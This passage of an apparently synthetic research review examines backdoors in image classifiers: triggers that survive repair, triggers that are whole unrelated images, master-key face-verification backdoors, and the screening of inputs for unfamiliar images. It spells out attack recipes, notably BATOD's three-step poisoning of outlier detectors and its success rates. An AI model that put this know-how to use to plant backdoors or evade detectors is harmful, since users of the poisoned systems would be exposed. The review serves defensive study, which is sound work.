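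The other paper, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), examines what remains after a defender has found a trigger and trained the model to ignore it. Gorka Abad also led the 2025 survey. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that many different patterns can set off the same backdoor. They call the difference between the average activations of clean and triggered images the backdoor direction. For each clean image, they then search for a faint change that raises the probability of the target class and moves the activations in that direction.

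The new patterns were tested on models that three kinds of repair had apparently fixed. After BAN's repair, the original triggers worked only 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the new patterns worked 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the original triggers worked 7% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%. Retraining on correctly labelled images with the known trigger also often left the new patterns effective.

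Some of the 74% to 87% may have little to do with the backdoor. A carefully computed change can make even a clean classifier choose a wrong label, and the search could alter each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255. Abad, Franch and colleagues recognise this problem and use the backdoor direction to address it, but their main results do not include the same search on a clean model, so it is hard to say how much comes from a surviving backdoor.

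If they are right, a defender could detect a backdoor by finding some pattern that sets it off, even if that pattern isn't the attacker's own trigger. A faint pattern on a traffic sign might then reveal a backdoor whose intended trigger is a cat. Harikumar and colleagues' Neural Cleanse results don't rule this out, because that method looks for one small pattern that works on every image, whereas this search computes a separate pattern for each. However, finding the backdoor direction requires triggered images, which a buyer of a traffic-sign model would not have.

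The result is less encouraging for repair, because an owner who found some of the attacker's cat pictures and trained the model to ignore them could not assume that other cat pictures no longer triggered the backdoor.

### The attacks in the tests

The same few attacks recur in all these evaluations. Besides those already described, they include SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the picture; SSBA, which hides a different mark in each host image; and LC, which leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct. The table lists each paper's attacks on image classifiers and whether any uses a complete image as the trigger, related or unrelated to the model's task.

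| Work | Attacks tested | Any host-free trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues (2025 survey) | *BadNets*, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor, Narcissus | No |
| BAN | *BadNets*, Blended, WaNet, input-aware, BPP, Adap-Blend, SSDT | No |
| TRODO | *BadNets*, Blended, WaNet, input-aware, BPP, SIG, SSBA, Color; TrojAI models | No |
| DISTIL | *BadNets*, Blended, WaNet, input-aware, BPP, SIG, SSBA, LC, LF, LIRA, TrojanNN; TrojAI models | No |
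| TRIM | *BadNets*, Blended, LC, Physical, Dynamic, Distributed, input-aware, VSSC, two triggers at once | No |
| *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* | *BadNets*, Blended, WaNet, input-aware | No |

The TrojAI models add coloured shapes and photo filters, but these also need a host image. Several attacks in the table change the whole picture, so the tests go well beyond small patches, but none of the tests includes either of the 2021 attacks. The detection figures for BAN, TRODO and DISTIL therefore give no direct evidence about whether these detectors would find a backdoor in a traffic-sign model that is triggered by a picture of a cat.

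The gap exists partly because these papers define a trigger as a change to an existing image. Mirzaei and colleagues describe it as something stamped onto an image of the source class. Abad, Franch and colleagues require the triggered image to stay within a small distance of the original, which rules out replacing an image of a sign with one of a cat. Other recent work treats triggers in a similar way. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) divides common triggers into patches, blended patterns and patterns that depend on the input, all of which are applied to an existing image. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) writes a triggered input as *T*(*x*), a function applied to a clean image *x*.

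Zhu and colleagues and Berta and colleagues did test detectors on whole-image triggers, but neither team ran BAN, TRODO or DISTIL on their models.

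## Whether the behaviour is harmful and whether screening inputs stops it

A traffic-sign classifier has no correct label for a cat, so labelling every cat "stop" is not an error in the usual sense. The model still classifies real signs as well as before. Wang and colleagues left mislabelled whole images out of their definition of a backdoor when they designed Neural Cleanse. A clean model also has to give the cat some label, and *Have You Stolen My Model?* (Hitaj and Mancini, 2018) compares this to rolling a die with one side for each class.

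This objection is fair if we consider the classifier alone. But a backdoor lets an attacker choose a result that would otherwise be arbitrary, and the surrounding system may have a correct response to a cat, such as ignoring it. The attacker's gain depends first on what a clean model would have done with the same images.

### Comparing with a clean model

Clean models often assign unrelated images to some classes more than others. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs become more alike and often approach the proportions of the classes in that data. Some GTSRB classes have far more images than others, so a clean model may be more likely to label a cat photo as one of the common signs. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) also found in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss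 for Out-of-distribution Detection* that trained models spread unrelated images unevenly over their classes.

Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple count, which would work equally well as a baseline for a backdoor. Show the trigger images to a clean model with *K* classes, and let *Nᵢ* be the number it assigns to class *i*. The clean model's rate for the target class *t* is then

*b* = *Nₜ* / (*N*₁ + … + *N*ₖ)

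If a backdoored model assigns a share *a* of the same images to *t*, the backdoor has added *a* − *b*. The CIFAR-10 model that used automobiles as triggers for "truck" had a success rate of 82.60%. The backdoor would have added 72.6 percentage points if clean models without an automobile class classified 10% of automobiles as trucks, but only 22.6 if they classified 60% that way.

Setting the baseline requires more than one clean model. Aiken and colleagues saw the rate vary widely during training, so they recommend comparing against the highest rate that occurs naturally. Lukas and colleagues used 30 clean models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, and tested every model on every set of key images.

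*Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (2017) instead estimates chance matches from simple probability. This estimate is a poor substitute for these tests when all the triggers share one target class, because a clean model that gives every cat the same label would match either all the chosen labels or none.

Harikumar and colleagues do not report this baseline, but for the unrelated-image attack it cannot average more than 20%. The backdoor therefore added an average of at least 61 percentage points on GTSRB and 71 on CIFAR-10, although the baseline for any single target could be much higher. Measuring a baseline for the left-out-class attack would require training new clean models without the missing class.

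### A door that should reject strangers

Suppose a face-recognition system unlocks a door for registered users. If it always chose the most likely user, it would let in every stranger even without a backdoor. A working system must reject strangers and cat images, for example by requiring a minimum confidence. A backdoor that makes the model confidently name a registered user lets an intruder in. The 2021 success rates count only the most likely label, so they do not measure how many cat images would pass a confidence threshold.

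Guo, Tondi and Barni built a backdoor for a similar system in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021). The user claims an identity, and a network decides whether the camera image and the stored photograph show the same person. The researchers trained the network on pairs of photographs. In a small share of the pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person".

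The trigger is a new, unaltered photograph of the attacker, who needs full control of the training. According to Guo and colleagues' overview, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1% of the pairs poisoned, and accuracy on clean data was 94%. The people in the test photographs were not in the training data, so the attacker could also impersonate users who registered after the model was built.

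*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes a backdoor that needs no training. The attacker alters the last layer's weights so that the system confuses two chosen people. For four pairs of celebrities, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time and accuracy stayed above 99%.

An attacker can get through a door controlled by face recognition in simpler ways. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) describes showing the camera a picture or video of a registered user, or a generated "master face" that matches several users. An attacker can also wear glasses printed with a pattern computed to fool the model. With a backdoor, the attacker needs no picture or disguise, and a live face should also pass checks designed to catch photographs and masks.

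A cat picture would not have that last advantage, though an attacker could give copies to several accomplices. Either backdoor is most useful to a supplier who has no access to the list of registered users, because someone who controls the list could add the intruder to it.

### A road-sign reader shown an everyday object

A road-sign reader should ignore an object that is not a sign. A false "stop" could make a car brake suddenly, and a false speed limit could make it drive too fast. *HALO* (2025), which presents a detector for unfamiliar inputs, similarly treats rejecting anomalous inputs as part of a traffic-sign model's job.

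The attacker must first get the trigger to the classifier. Gu and colleagues' system located the sign in a street scene before classifying it, and such a system might never send a picture of a cat to the classifier. Harikumar and colleagues gave their classifiers whole images directly, so their results do not cover this step.

Putting up a counterfeit stop sign would be easier, since it would work on many makes of car and needs no access to model training. Unlike a counterfeit sign, a cat poster would not be mistaken for a sign by human drivers, and only cars with the backdoored model would react to it. That could help someone who wants to target particular cars without attracting attention. But the attacker could get much the same result by putting a sticker on a real sign, which the locating step should already accept. The case for harm is therefore weaker here than at the door.

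### Two kinds of detector

The natural countermeasure is to screen the classifier's inputs with an out-of-distribution detector, so that images unlike the task's own never receive a label. The simplest detectors reject an image if the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, is at or below a threshold. Related methods use the classifier's activations instead of its probabilities.

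A backdoored model's confidence is a poor guide for screening inputs because the training that plants the backdoor also raises confidence on trigger images. For a cat labelled "stop", the usual training loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for "stop". The loss falls towards zero as *p* approaches 1. A loss of 0.05, for example, means a confidence of about 95%, so the detector would accept the cat as confidently classified.

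Screening activations may be no safer than screening inputs. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) describes noise images computed to produce almost the same activations as real traffic signs in a classifier with over 99% accuracy. Any detector that uses only those activations will miss such images. The classifier had no backdoor, so an attacker who also controls the training should have an easier task.

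The other kind of detector is built independently of the classifier. For example, the defender might train a separate network to recognise traffic signs from trusted pictures. This network has never been trained to treat a cat as "stop", so it should not accept a cat as a sign. It loses this advantage if it comes from the same dishonest supplier or is trained on the same poisoned data.

### Screening out watermark images

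Hitaj and Mancini tested a detector on triggers much like those of 2021, the abstract key images that Adi and colleagues use as watermarks. They trained a small network on top of the stolen model's feature extractor to separate ordinary photographs from abstract images. The thief would then give suspected key images a random label instead of the owner's. The detector was 93% to 96% accurate with five standard ImageNet networks.

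This shows that a classifier's own features can help recognise unrelated images, but the thief had two advantages over a buyer. The thief knew what kind of image to look for and could train the detector on examples, whereas a buyer would not know to collect images of cats. The thief could also tolerate more false alarms than a buyer, who would find it hard to use a road-sign reader that rejected 5% of real signs. The five networks also seem to have had no watermarks, in which case the test did not show whether a backdoor changes the features.

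Hitaj and Mancini also tested a defence that doesn't use a detector. They combined several stolen digit classifiers, each with a different owner's watermark, and returned the label with the most votes. Owners could verify at most 25.5% of their key images on average with seven models, and 34% with three. A buyer could combine models from unrelated suppliers in the same way, because a cat picture that triggers one model should get arbitrary labels from the rest. A one-in-three success rate would still be too high for a model that controls a door if an intruder could try several pictures.

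### Backdooring the detector

*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents BATOD, a backdoor attack on the detector itself. BATOD has two kinds of trigger. An "in-trigger" makes an unrelated image look ordinary to the detector, and an "out-trigger" makes an ordinary image look unrelated. Mirzaei also worked on TRODO and DISTIL.

The attacker has a tenth of the training data and trains a stand-in model on it. The attacker then creates the in-triggers as follows:

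1. Distort ordinary images heavily, for example by rotating and blurring them, to imitate unrelated ones.
2. For each class, compute a faint pattern that makes the stand-in model assign the distorted images to that class.
3. Add the patterns to half of the distorted images and put these in the training data under the class labels.

To make the out-triggers, the attacker computes patterns that lower the stand-in model's confidence. The attacker then adds each altered image to the training data once under every possible label, so the victim's model learns to give low-confidence predictions whenever the pattern is present.

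The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unrelated image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. For a CIFAR-10 model with BATOD, AUROC was 90.3% without triggers and 7.3% with them, so the detector nearly always scored unrelated images with triggers as less suspicious than ordinary ones. None of the seven backdoor defences raised the 7.3% figure above 15.8%. Nine earlier attacks, including the *BadNets* patch, left AUROC between 46.8% and 68.4%.

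Changing how the detector scores images did not help. On street scenes, AUROC with triggers was 2.3% when the score was the model's confidence and between 2.5% and 7.3% for three alternative scores, two of which use the model's inner features. All four scores come from the backdoored model, which is the main reason to prefer an independent detector.

BATOD's triggers are patterns added to images, so its results are not direct evidence about a backdoor triggered by cat images. The attack also poisons about 10% of the training data, compared with 0.13% for the GTSRB models of 2021. Still, labelling cat images "stop" resembles the in-trigger method without the added pattern, since both teach the classifier to treat an unrelated image as an ordinary member of a class. Nobody appears to have measured out-of-distribution detection on models with the 2021 backdoors, or tested BATOD against an independent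 detector.

### Detection rates on clean models

Published detection rates for clean models show how well screening could work if the backdoor did not interfere. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) tests a GTSRB classifier with unrelated images from six sources, including CIFAR-10, but reports only averages. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) uses eight sources, apparently not including CIFAR-10. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) tests CIFAR-10 against GTSRB directly, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

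The last column shows the share of unrelated images that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones.

| Task | Unrelated images | Detector | AUROC | Unrelated images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Six sources, including CIFAR-10 | Classifier's confidence | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| GTSRB | Six sources, including CIFAR-10 | Confidence, after training with other unrelated images | 99.9% | 0.02% |
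| GTSRB | Eight sources | Classifier's confidence | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| GTSRB | Eight sources | Best combined method | 99.95% | 0.13% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 only | Separate autoencoder | 91.5% | Not given |
| CIFAR-10 | Six sources, without GTSRB | Classifier's confidence | 91.6% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six sources, without GTSRB | Confidence, after training with other unrelated images | 98.5% | 4.5% |

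A clean traffic-sign classifier's confidence distinguishes unrelated images from signs very well, but a backdoor is likely to make that score unreliable for its trigger images. The autoencoder is the only detector in the table that does not use a classifier, and it is the weakest on GTSRB. If its scores for signs and CIFAR-10 images were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that accepted 95% of signs would also accept about 38% of the CIFAR-10 images.

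A defender could get a better independent detector by training a second classifier on trusted signs and using its confidence. But someone with enough labelled signs to do that may not need to buy a model. A detector that only tells signs from other pictures is less demanding to train, because the signs need no class labels.

The 2025 work on Markov logic networks uses separate neural networks to predict a sign's class, shape and colour, then checks for contradictions, such as a stop sign that is not red and octagonal. A cat labelled "stop" might fail this check if only the class network had a backdoor. On clean models, the rules alone reached an AUROC of 86.2%, but this fell to 53.6% when the networks shared most of their layers, so independence between the networks matters even without an attacker.

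Good results on traffic signs may not carry over to other tasks. For networks that predict features of faces, such as grey hair, the same work reports an AUROC of 48.7% for the model's confidence, about the same as guessing. A method based on activations reached 95.1%.

Small computed changes can also defeat a detector. In the 2020 tests on GTSRB, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 raised the share of unrelated images that passed a check on the classifier's confidence from 1.1% to 97.6%. An attacker who sends digital images could make such changes to a picture of a cat, but someone holding a photograph up to a camera has much less control over the pixels.

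### Triggers that look like ordinary inputs

An attacker who expects screening can choose a less unusual trigger, as some watermark designers already have. *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (2019) proposes key images that resemble ordinary data, in response to detectors like Hitaj and Mancini's. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, also avoid out-of-distribution key images because anomaly detectors can find them.

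The left-out-class attack already uses such triggers. A detector trained to recognise German traffic signs in general would probably accept a "keep right" sign, even if the classifier has no label for it. To reject it, the detector would need to distinguish the signs the classifier covers from those it doesn't.

The face-recognition door has the same problem. A detector that rejects everything except faces would stop an intruder holding a picture of a cat, but it would accept the intruder's own face. To keep the intruder out, the defender needs a second system that independently tells registered users from strangers, which is what the backdoored model was supposed to do.
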